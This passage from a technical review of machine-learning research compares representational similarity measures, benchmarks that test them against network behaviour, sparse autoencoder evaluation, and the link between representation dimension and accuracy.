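| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on *local* relationships, meaning which inputs are near which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found little evidence that global geometry converges. CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends on the exact distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration, so models seem to place the same inputs near each other but at different distances.

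The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA isn't negligible, however, and the values depend on which models one includes. The RV coefficient, an older measure, is identical to linear CKA on centred data. Its correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31, rather than to 0.45, because Gröger and colleagues calculated it for the 48 pairs that involve one family of vision models.

### Is the convergence only local?

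*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing mutual nearest neighbours with CKA changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The trend could disappear in CKA for either reason, so the paper compares all four combinations of local or global scale with neighbour identity or distance.

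For the global measure without distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that appear in both models' trees, for which chance is $2/n$, or 0.002 for 1,024 inputs. For the measures with distances, they kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \ell - \log \ell'|}{t}\right),$$

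where $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller $t$ is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when $t=1$, 0.39 when $t=0.1$ and almost zero when $t=0.01$.

After calibration, overlap between spanning trees increased with model size much as overlap between neighbours did. When You and colleagues required the distances to match, both scores fell at nearly the same rate:

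| Strictness $t$ | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The weights can only lower a score, so some drop is automatic. The trend with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. therefore argue that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. However, a strict score depends on the few links whose lengths nearly match, so it is also noisier, and noise weakens trends too.

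The evidence for global convergence from spanning trees is mostly evidence about nearest neighbours. The tree connects all the inputs with the least total length, so it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. This helps to explain why You and colleagues saw a rank correlation of 0.968 between their local and global scores. Shi and colleagues found more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but no established trend with size among them.

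Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence against global convergence. Chance levels for CKA depend on a layer's effective dimension, so the highest shuffled score can come from a different layer than the highest real one. For example, a model might have one layer that scores 0.30 with a chance level of 0.05, and another that scores 0.28 with a chance level of 0.25. Calibrated on its own, the first layer scores 0.26. Calibrating the maximum instead compares 0.30 with a threshold of about 0.25, which lowers the score to 0.07. If larger models are more likely to contain a layer with a high chance level, this procedure lowers their scores more. For the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from features of single models, without comparing models. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through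 the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign.

The correlations in the table partly support this. Debiasing already removes most of the effect of width, yet debiased CKA still correlated with ability at 0.65. This correlation disappeared only when Gröger and colleagues calibrated the maximum. It therefore remains unclear whether models converge globally.

The local result also depends on the size of the collection searched. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, and they may have little in common beyond a broad category. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from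 0.058 to 0.001. For example, a vision model might retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car.

Both scores are still far above chance, which also falls as the collection grows. But as Koepke and colleagues argue, chance is the wrong comparison for a claim about convergence, because identical representations would score 1 at every size. Overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed stable in the larger collections, and so did overlap between vision and language when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the change of scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer than ten out of 1,024. The two accounts are compatible, because vision and language models agree on coarse groups but much less on the order within them. A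 bigger problem for the original hypothesis is that the trend with language ability weakened greatly in a collection of a million, and levelled off for recent models even in the original test.

### Untrained networks and random labels

Shuffling breaks the match between the two systems' inputs, so it only tests whether they respond to the same inputs in related ways, which untrained networks can also do. If two networks apply different random weights to inputs with $d = 50$ independent dimensions, and each has $Q = 1,000$ linear neurons, the formula $Q/(Q+d)$ gives a CKA of 0.95. This is because the random weights nearly preserve the geometry of the inputs in both networks. Gröger and colleagues report that calibrated CKA was zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but this cannot hold in general. Attributing a similarity to learning requires comparing it with the similarity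 between untrained networks.

Probes need a similar control. Suppose a researcher trains one to predict a word's part of speech from a network's activity. High accuracy may mean that the network represents parts of speech, or that the probe has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

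Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 97 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 7 points, so the 97 per cent is weak evidence about the network. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes with a hidden layer were much less selective than linear ones, although their accuracy on real tasks was similar. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but those on its second layer were more selective.

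A random-label control can miss cases where the network's own weights contribute nothing to the result. Heap and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often judge the features by asking a language model to describe what activates each one, then scoring how well the description predicts when the feature is active. The scores for random transformers were broadly similar to those for trained ones.

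A transformer with random weights still preserves information about which word it received, so a feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to describe and earns a high score. Heap and colleagues also found signs that features in trained models were more abstract, responding to a wider range of words, so high scores in random models do not mean that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained ones. The average score did not show this difference, so researchers who use such a score as evidence of what a model has learned also need to report it for an untrained copy.

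## Benchmarks that score similarity measures by behaviour

A similarity measure can pass every test on synthetic data and still fail to predict whether two trained networks behave alike, so researchers build benchmarks to test this directly. They collect many networks, record how differently each pair behaves, compute a similarity score for each pair, and check whether ranking the pairs by score matches ranking them by behaviour. They compare only rankings because nobody knows how many extra disagreements a given drop in CKA should correspond to.

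Suppose four pairs of image classifiers disagree on different shares of images, and two invented distance measures give these values:

| Pair | Images on which the two networks disagree | Distance by measure A | Distance by measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the ranks. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between pair $i$'s rank by behaviour and its rank by distance, and $n$ is the number of pairs, then

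$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Measure A swaps pairs 2 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Measure B puts the first three pairs in reverse order, which gives a sum of 8 and a correlation of 0.2. Kendall's $\tau$, a common alternative, takes the pairs two at a time and counts how often the measure orders them correctly. Measure A gets five of the six comparisons right and one wrong, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

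With only four pairs, a random order gives a rank correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. Ten networks make 45 pairs, and if those pairs were independent, a correlation of about 0.3 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. But each network appears in nine pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a correlation just above the threshold is weak evidence. A rank correlation does ignore any inflation that is the same for every pair, so the high chance levels of CKA matter less here, provided the networks have similar effective dimensions and receive the same inputs.

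### Deleted components, new seeds and unusual inputs

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) set out the approach that later benchmarks follow in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They wanted a measure to be *sensitive*, meaning that it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and *specific*, meaning that it doesn't respond to changes that don't. (Pohl and colleagues use these words differently, for relations between a neural response and a feature of the world.) They compared linear CKA, the Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of the activity.

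The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons, that differed only in their random seed. Such models make very similar predictions on ordinary inputs, so their matching layers should be similar. Under PWCCA, however, one network's seventh layer was farther from the other network's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did much better, and the Procrustes distance could tell layers apart once they were four or five layers apart.

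To check sensitivity, they deleted principal components from a BERT layer, smallest first, and trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from what remained. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance between the damaged layer and the original exceeded the usual distance between two networks with different seeds. The probe was 80 per cent accurate before any deletion, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

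| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The damaged layer's CKA distance from the original stayed smaller than that of a second training run until accuracy had dropped by 17 points.

The algebra explains why. If a layer has variances $\lambda_i$ along its principal components, linear CKA between the layer and a damaged copy is

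$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Suppose ten components have a variance of 10 each and the other 758 have a variance of 0.1. Deleting the 758 small components removes 43 per cent of the total variance, but CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.996, because CKA squares the variances and so gives the small ones very little weight. The squared Procrustes distance, which runs from 0 to 2 when both representations have unit norm, rises to 0.49.

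Networks in practice seldom differ by the loss of their 700 smallest components, so this test exposes a weakness of CKA without showing how much it matters. Ding and colleagues therefore also built benchmarks from larger collections of networks. In each collection they chose the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference, and correlated every other representation's distance from it with the gap in accuracy. They chose a strong reference because two poor networks can have the same accuracy while making quite different mistakes. These are the Spearman correlations for language models:

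| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both training seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both training seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
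| *Average* | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The paper recommends the Procrustes distance as the most consistent of the three measures. But the Procrustes distance has only a small lead over CKA, mostly from the benchmark with deleted components. Without that benchmark, both average 0.52. For image networks, CKA scored slightly higher, at 0.307 against 0.303.

The correlations depend far more on the collection of networks than on the measure. They are highest when the collection includes different layers or damaged copies, which differ so much in probe accuracy that almost any sensible measure can tell them apart. The correlations drop when the networks differ only in their seeds. Probes also measure what a researcher can read from a layer, which may not be what the network itself uses.

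HANS is a stricter test, since it uses the network's own answers. The 100 networks all started from the same pretrained BERT model and had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. HANS contains sentences on which models that rely on shared words should fail, such as "The judge was followed by the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The judge followed the lawyer". Accuracy on this kind of item ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences only, but they still correlated with the differences in accuracy on HANS. This also complicates the specificity test, because some differences between seeds affect behaviour.

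None of the measures did well on the two stress tests, or on corrupted images, where the correlations were about 0.05. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy on the stress tests varied too little, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning is harder to capture together. They present these cases as a challenge for future measures.

### Six tests and no overall winner

Difference in accuracy is a coarse measure of behaviour, and three similarity measures are a small sample. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 24 measures and 14 network architectures that process images, language or graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

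There are two ways to establish which representations a measure should rate as similar. *Grounding by prediction* uses the networks' outputs. If two networks give different answers, their representations should differ. *Grounding by design* uses the way researchers trained the networks. For example, networks trained on correct labels should resemble one another more than they resemble networks trained on random labels. Grounding by design doesn't require comparing outputs, but it assumes that the training had the intended effect.

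ReSi has two tests grounded by prediction. One correlates similarity with differences in accuracy. The other correlates it with differences in individual outputs, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The four tests grounded by design check whether a measure can

- separate networks whose training labels contained different shares of random labels;
- separate networks that relied to different degrees on an artificial shortcut, a feature added to the inputs that gives away the label;
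- separate networks that trained on differently altered copies of the data;
- give higher scores to nearby layers of one network than to distant ones.

For the three tests of separation, Klabunde and colleagues sort all pairs by similarity and compute the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every same-group pair comes before every mixed pair. Random scores would give about the fraction of pairs that are same-group pairs, which for five groups of five networks is 50 of 300, or about 0.17. The table has the results for BERT models on film-review sentences. Jaccard is the nearest-neighbour measure from the first section. A negative value means the measure orders the pairs the wrong way round.

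| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Output difference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Altered data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

No measure is best in every case. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, ranks first for images. Procrustes distance is always in the top half. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but performs poorly on both tests grounded by prediction. However, it had the highest correlation of the three measures compared in Ding and colleagues' deletion benchmark, which also used BERT.

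Small choices in how a measure is calculated can greatly change its score. ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to unit norm. For one graph network, the correlation with output differences was 0.63 with the rescaling and −0.18 without it. A result reported for "the Procrustes distance" is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say which version it used.

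Individual outputs also proved a better standard than accuracy for testing similarity measures. In the paper's detailed results, which cover one network and dataset in each domain, no measure's correlation with accuracy differences exceeded 0.42, while the best correlations with output differences were 0.63 for graphs, 0.56 for language and 0.45 for images. The prediction tests use networks that differ only in their random seed, which rules out other explanations for a difference but also leaves little variation in accuracy to predict.

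Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge problems with both kinds of grounding. Two networks may give different outputs because their final classifiers differ, even if their representations match. In the tests grounded by design, nobody can fully control what a network learns. All the tests except layer order use only the last hidden layer, and the largest language model in the benchmark has 1.7 billion parameters, so the rankings may not hold for middle layers or for much larger models.

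### Agreement with behaviour, or separation of families

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image networks with different architectures and training, including some with random weights. They used 20 sets of images, from stylised photographs to faces and flowers. For each set, they trained a linear readout on each network's activity and compared the readouts' decisions in several ways, such as which images they got wrong and which classes they confused.

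The behavioural comparisons agreed with one another much better than the similarity measures did, with mean correlations of 0.85 and 0.58. Averaged over the image sets, the similarity measures correlated with behaviour as follows:

| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well a linear regression on one network's activity predicts another's. Its low score matters because neuroscientists often use it to compare networks with brains. Bo and colleagues attribute the low score to the flexibility of regression, which can predict even an untrained network's activity from a trained network's.

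Two features of the study probably raise the correlations for CKA and the Procrustes distance. First, the study defines behaviour as the decisions of linear readouts, and Harvey and colleagues' theorems tie both measures to the average agreement between such readouts. CCA also measures agreement between readouts, but under a different penalty on the weights, so the theorems don't imply a high score for every measure. Second, the contrast between trained and untrained networks is very large. If four of the 19 networks had random weights, 60 of the 171 pairs would contain one trained and one untrained network. A measure that gave those pairs low scores would correlate well with behaviour even if it ordered the trained networks badly. Bo and colleagues accept that they tested only coarse distinctions and that a different readout could change the result.

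They measured such contrasts with a statistic called $d'$, which compares the similarity of networks within a group with the similarity between groups:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}.$$

If similarity averages 0.8 within groups and 0.5 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, $d'$ is 3. The Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks with a $d'$ of 3.73, while CCA and linear predictivity stayed below 0.6. Every behavioural comparison also separated these groups, with a $d'$ of at least 1.68. But the behavioural comparisons hardly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, with a $d'$ of at most 0.61. *Soft matching*, which pairs up individual neurons instead of mixing them, reached 1.61.

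In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) ranked similarity measures by how well each separated families of image networks. They grouped 35 networks into families by architecture and by whether they had learned from labels.

| Measure | $d'$ between families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
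| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA, a version of CCA that first drops small components | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit one network to another, separation fell as the fit became more flexible, from matching neurons to rotation to any linear map. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to tell visual areas apart using brain scans of people looking at photographs. Combining all the measures raised $d'$ to 12.42 for the networks. Their method of combining measures strengthens links that several measures support and weakens the rest, so it sharpens groups by design. The combined score also no longer corresponds to any one property of the activity.

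A measure can separate model families well because it tracks behaviour badly, or the reverse. Suppose two convolutional networks and two transformers give identical answers to every input. A measure that tracks behaviour should give all six pairs the same high score, so it cannot separate the families. To separate them perfectly, a measure has to give low scores to the four pairs that mix the families, although their behaviour is the same. Soft matching separates families better than the Procrustes distance in both studies, but the Procrustes distance has the highest correlation with behaviour in Bo and colleagues' study.

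The two criteria agree on some measures. CKA does well by both and the CCA measures do badly by both, perhaps because a very flexible fit hides most differences between networks, whether or not they affect behaviour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as functionally similar if a given class of readouts can use them equally well for a task, and argues that representational similarity is sufficient for this but not necessary. Functional similarity becomes harder to achieve as tasks become more fine-grained, and in the limit, where the task is to reconstruct the input, it becomes representational similarity. The result concerns what a readout *could* extract, so it is consistent with the earlier example of two networks with identical hidden layers and unrelated outputs.

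### Proxy scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who design sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. They want features that correspond to meaningful concepts, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They therefore rely on proxies, mainly sparsity (how few features are active at once) and fidelity (how well those features reconstruct the activity). One measure of fidelity is the share of the language model's performance that survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activity:

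$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H_0$ is the loss with the activity set to zero, and $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction. If these are 2, 10 and 2.4, the score is 0.95. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible input could get a perfect score with only one active feature per input, but it would explain nothing.

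In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether better proxy scores lead to more useful features. They trained over 200 autoencoders with seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. For one metric, spurious correlation removal, they trained a probe to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender are confounded, then deleted a few features linked to gender and checked whether the probe recognised professions more accurately. Another metric, RAVEL, tests whether editing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates Paris with the French language.

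The proxies were a poor guide to performance on the eight metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, balanced sparsity and fidelity slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the metrics. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly reports that autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's predictions matched others on prediction loss but did notably worse on several SAEBench metrics, including RAVEL.

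However, several of the metrics are diagnostic tests rather than practical tasks, and they need validation too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six scores from the suite, which he had helped build. He trained autoencoders on synthetic activity with 16,384 known features, and also scored a perfect autoencoder made from the true features. On spurious correlation removal, the perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting a concept's features damages only the probe for that concept. At its standard setting, this score had a correlation of −0.03 with the recovery of true features. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as real autoencoders trained for longer.

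These two metrics are among the five on which Matryoshka did best, so the case for that design is weaker than it first appeared. The other three are sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, passed Chanin's check, and its scores correlated at up to 0.87 with the recovery of true features. RAVEL gave stable scores, but he could not test it on synthetic activity because it requires a real language model. He did not audit feature absorption, which tests for features with unexplained gaps, such as a feature for words starting with S that misses some of them. There is therefore still evidence that proxies do not match usefulness, but it comes from fewer metrics. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks.

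### Does the choice of behaviour decide the winner?

How a measure ranks depends to a large extent on the benchmark. With the same family of language models, PWCCA comes first on HANS and last on layer depth. A researcher who favours a measure can probably find a benchmark that supports it, and one who designs a new measure can adjust it until it does well. For example, *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) uses ReSi and one of Ding and colleagues' tests to score new versions of CKA, some of which combine several layers, and reports the best results so far in several settings. Such results are more convincing when the measure also does well on a behaviour that played no part in its design.

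Benchmark designers mostly accept the objection but draw different conclusions from it. Ding and colleagues call for many more benchmarks, and regard a measure as good if it correlates with behaviour consistently across them. They don't expect any single correlation to be close to 1, since networks differ in many ways and each test captures only one. But an average over many tests still depends on which tests are included. Karvonen and colleagues don't combine their eight metrics, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Klabunde and colleagues advise choosing a measure to suit the task. For differences in outputs, they suggest Jaccard similarity for image networks, distance correlation (a close relative of CKA) for language models and RSA for graphs.

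Bo and colleagues reply that a measure should not give a high score to networks that behave very differently, but it may give a low score to networks that behave alike, because different internal workings can produce the same behaviour. This standard is reasonable, but a correlation doesn't implement it, because it penalises both kinds of mismatch. For example, the square and the rectangle have identical outputs but a CKA of 0.71. A benchmark based on correlation would count this against CKA, even though the representations differ. A benchmark that followed Bo and colleagues' standard would count as errors only the high scores for networks that behave differently.

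Ding and colleagues argue against defining the difference between two networks by behaviour alone, because a handful of behavioural tests may miss differences that appear on other inputs and that a measure of the activity might reveal. Their result on HANS supports this, since distances computed from ordinary sentences correlated with failures on other sentences. But the correlation was only about 0.5 on HANS and at most 0.24 on the two stress tests. A large distance is therefore a reason to test the networks on more kinds of input, but networks with a small distance between them may still fail in different places.

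## Dimension compared with accuracy and difficulty

Dimension is measured on a single network, whereas similarity benchmarks score pairs of networks, so researchers compare dimension with the network's accuracy or with the difficulty of its inputs. Some of the correlations are strong, but their sign changes from study to study. Model size, sentence length, the predictability of the text and the number of inputs can each produce a correlation that has little to do with dimension itself.

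### Last-layer dimension in image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) reported that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in their last hidden layer were more accurate on test images. They did not find this relationship in untrained networks, in networks trained on random labels, or when they used linear estimates of dimension, such as those based on PCA. They concluded that networks that generalise place their inputs near a low-dimensional surface that may be curved.

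Networks differ in many ways besides dimension, and following one network through training removes some of these differences. According to *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), Ma and colleagues did this with clean and with noisy labels. With clean labels, the last layer's dimension fell steadily while test accuracy rose. With noisy labels, the dimension fell at first and then rose as the network overfitted, while test accuracy rose and then fell. The architecture and the number of parameters stayed the same, so neither can explain the reversal.

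A fall in dimension towards the output may also reflect only narrower layers, because a layer of 10 neurons has at most 10 dimensions whatever the network has learned. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses architectures chosen to keep the width as constant as possible, but one of these still shrinks from 25,088 neurons to 10. Transformers mostly avoid this problem because their residual stream has the same width at every layer.

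### How model size can produce the correlation

Suppose a researcher measures nine language models, three of each size. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives a model's dimension followed by its accuracy.

| Parameters | Model A | Model B | Model C | Correlation within this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24, 50% | 25, 53% | 26, 50% | 0 |
| 7 billion | 18, 62% | 19, 63% | 20, 67% | 0.94 |
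| 70 billion | 12, 76% | 13, 74% | 14, 78% | 0.50 |

The correlation between dimension and accuracy is −0.96 across all nine models, but zero or positive among models of the same size. The overall correlation is negative only because the larger models here have lower dimensions and are also more accurate. Choosing the lower-dimensional of any two 7-billion-parameter models would always give the less accurate one.

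In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size. They compared more than 40 measures with the gap between each network's training and test performance. For each setting, they computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the measure and the gap as that setting alone changed, then averaged the results across settings. A measure that only tracks width can score well when width varies but not when other settings do, so its average stays low.

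A 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, applied the same idea. The organisers scored each measure by how much information it added about the generalisation gap once the training settings were known. Most of the measures in the 2019 study concerned a network's weights or the confidence of its predictions, so the study did not test Ansuini and colleagues' result, but its method applies directly to dimension.

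### A study of 52 classifiers with the opposite sign

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with 1.2 million to 306 million parameters and accuracies from 58 to 86 per cent. For each network, Yadav computed the participation ratio of the final representation on 2,000 images. This ratio had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, so networks with a *higher* dimension tended to be more accurate. With images from CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, the correlation was 0.64.

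Yadav controlled for size with a partial correlation, predicting both the participation ratio and the accuracy from the logarithm of the number of parameters and then correlating the errors of the two predictions. The correlation rose to 0.67 on ImageNet images and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images, so a simple effect of size cannot explain it.

Architecture family could still explain the correlation across the 52 networks. All four ConvNeXt networks in the sample exceed 82 per cent accuracy, while both SqueezeNets are at about 58 per cent. These families also differ in the width of their last layer and in how their developers trained them. A few such differences can produce a correlation across the whole sample, and the partial correlation doesn't remove them. Correlations within each family would be more informative.

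This result is based on the participation ratio, a linear measure, whereas Ansuini and colleagues found theirs only with an estimate of intrinsic dimension, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Yadav cites the earlier study as evidence that dimension predicts accuracy, but the two findings have opposite signs and cannot together support a single claim about "dimension".

The sign of the correlation also changes within Yadav's preprint. Across eight language encoders fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, participation ratio correlated with accuracy at −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for size. Yadav suggests that encoders compress their inputs to separate classes, while models that generate text expand them to choose among many words. This suggestion cannot explain why the encoders differ from the ImageNet networks, which also learned to separate classes.

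The number of classes may be a better explanation. Late in training, a good classifier tends to gather the inputs of each class around one point and to spread these points evenly, a pattern known as neural collapse. With $K$ equally common classes, the points vary equally in $K-1$ directions, so

$$\mathrm{PR} = K-1.$$

One possible explanation is that a classifier improves as its participation ratio approaches one less than the number of classes. A sentiment classifier, which separates positive from negative reviews, would then improve as its ratio falls towards 1. The most accurate encoder had a ratio of 1.27 and the least accurate had 4.43. An ImageNet classifier, which has 1,000 classes, could improve as its ratio rises towards 999. Nobody has tested this explanation on these networks, but it would make the sign of the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy depend on the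 task.

Two other experiments in the preprint seem to show a reversal like the one in the invented table. In one, Yadav trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10, and across architectures the participation ratio rose with accuracy, from 1.9 at 84 per cent to 4.2 at 95 per cent. The other experiment included three of the same architectures, and each had lower accuracy but a higher participation ratio than in the first. ResNet18, for example, went from 94.4 per cent accuracy and a participation ratio of 4.1 to 86.8 per cent and 9.8. The experiments may have recorded slightly different layers, so their participation ratios may not be directly comparable.

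Yadav also reports a correlation of 0.69 for 15 language models that generate text, and the abstract presents it as a link with "representation quality". But the preprint gives no accuracies for these models. The correlation is between the participation ratio of the last layer and a quantity called total compression,

$$\mathcal C = \log\frac{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{last}}}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{first}}},$$

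which has that same participation ratio in its numerator. If the first and last layers were completely unrelated and their logarithms varied equally, $\mathcal C$ would still have a correlation of $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, with the logarithm of the last layer's participation ratio. The reported value is therefore about what one would expect by chance.

### Last-layer dimension in language models

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Abhinav Joshi and colleagues tested the link between dimension and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's feedforward output at the last token of each question, where the model has to choose an answer. Their main estimator was Gride, which uses more distant neighbours than TwoNN.

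Joshi and colleagues found that, for six models from the Llama family, a lower dimension went with higher accuracy on all nine datasets they compared. The correlation was −0.72 on one set of film reviews but only −0.02 on the humanities questions of MMLU, a broad exam for language models. When they included every model that scored above chance, from any family, the correlations ranged from −0.81 to 0.25. They therefore call last-layer dimension a "very weak" proxy for how well a model generalises.

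In the larger group of models, the correlation is close to zero or positive on the four groups of MMLU subjects, but it is still −0.66 or stronger on two sets of film reviews and one test of causal reasoning. Their claim that it disappears in this group is therefore only partly true. The film reviews may differ from MMLU because they have the same two answers throughout, whereas MMLU's options change with every question. A confident model might then produce fewer distinct patterns for the reviews, but this would not explain the causal reasoning test, whose options also change.

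Six models are too few to establish the Llama correlations. With six independent points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and none of them is. Llama 3 8B Instruct also has a large influence on the results. It has the lowest dimension of the six on every dataset with published figures for each model, and the highest accuracy on nearly all of them. Without it, the three strongest correlations weaken from about −0.7 to between −0.41 and −0.46.

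Three of the six models are versions of the other three, trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations, so the same figures also allow a comparison between models of equal size. The table shows how often the version with the lower dimension was also the more accurate one, across the eight datasets from the correlation analysis that have figures for each model.

| Pair of models | Lower dimension, higher accuracy |
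|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 3 of 8 datasets |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 5 of 8 |
| Llama 3 8B and its instruct version | 8 of 8 |

The Llama 3 pair fits the expected pattern perfectly, so model size is not the only source of the correlation. But the Llama 2 pairs fit it little better than chance. The pattern can also fail between model families. On the social science questions of MMLU, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct have similar accuracies (68 and 70 per cent) but different dimensions (22.9 and 13.6).

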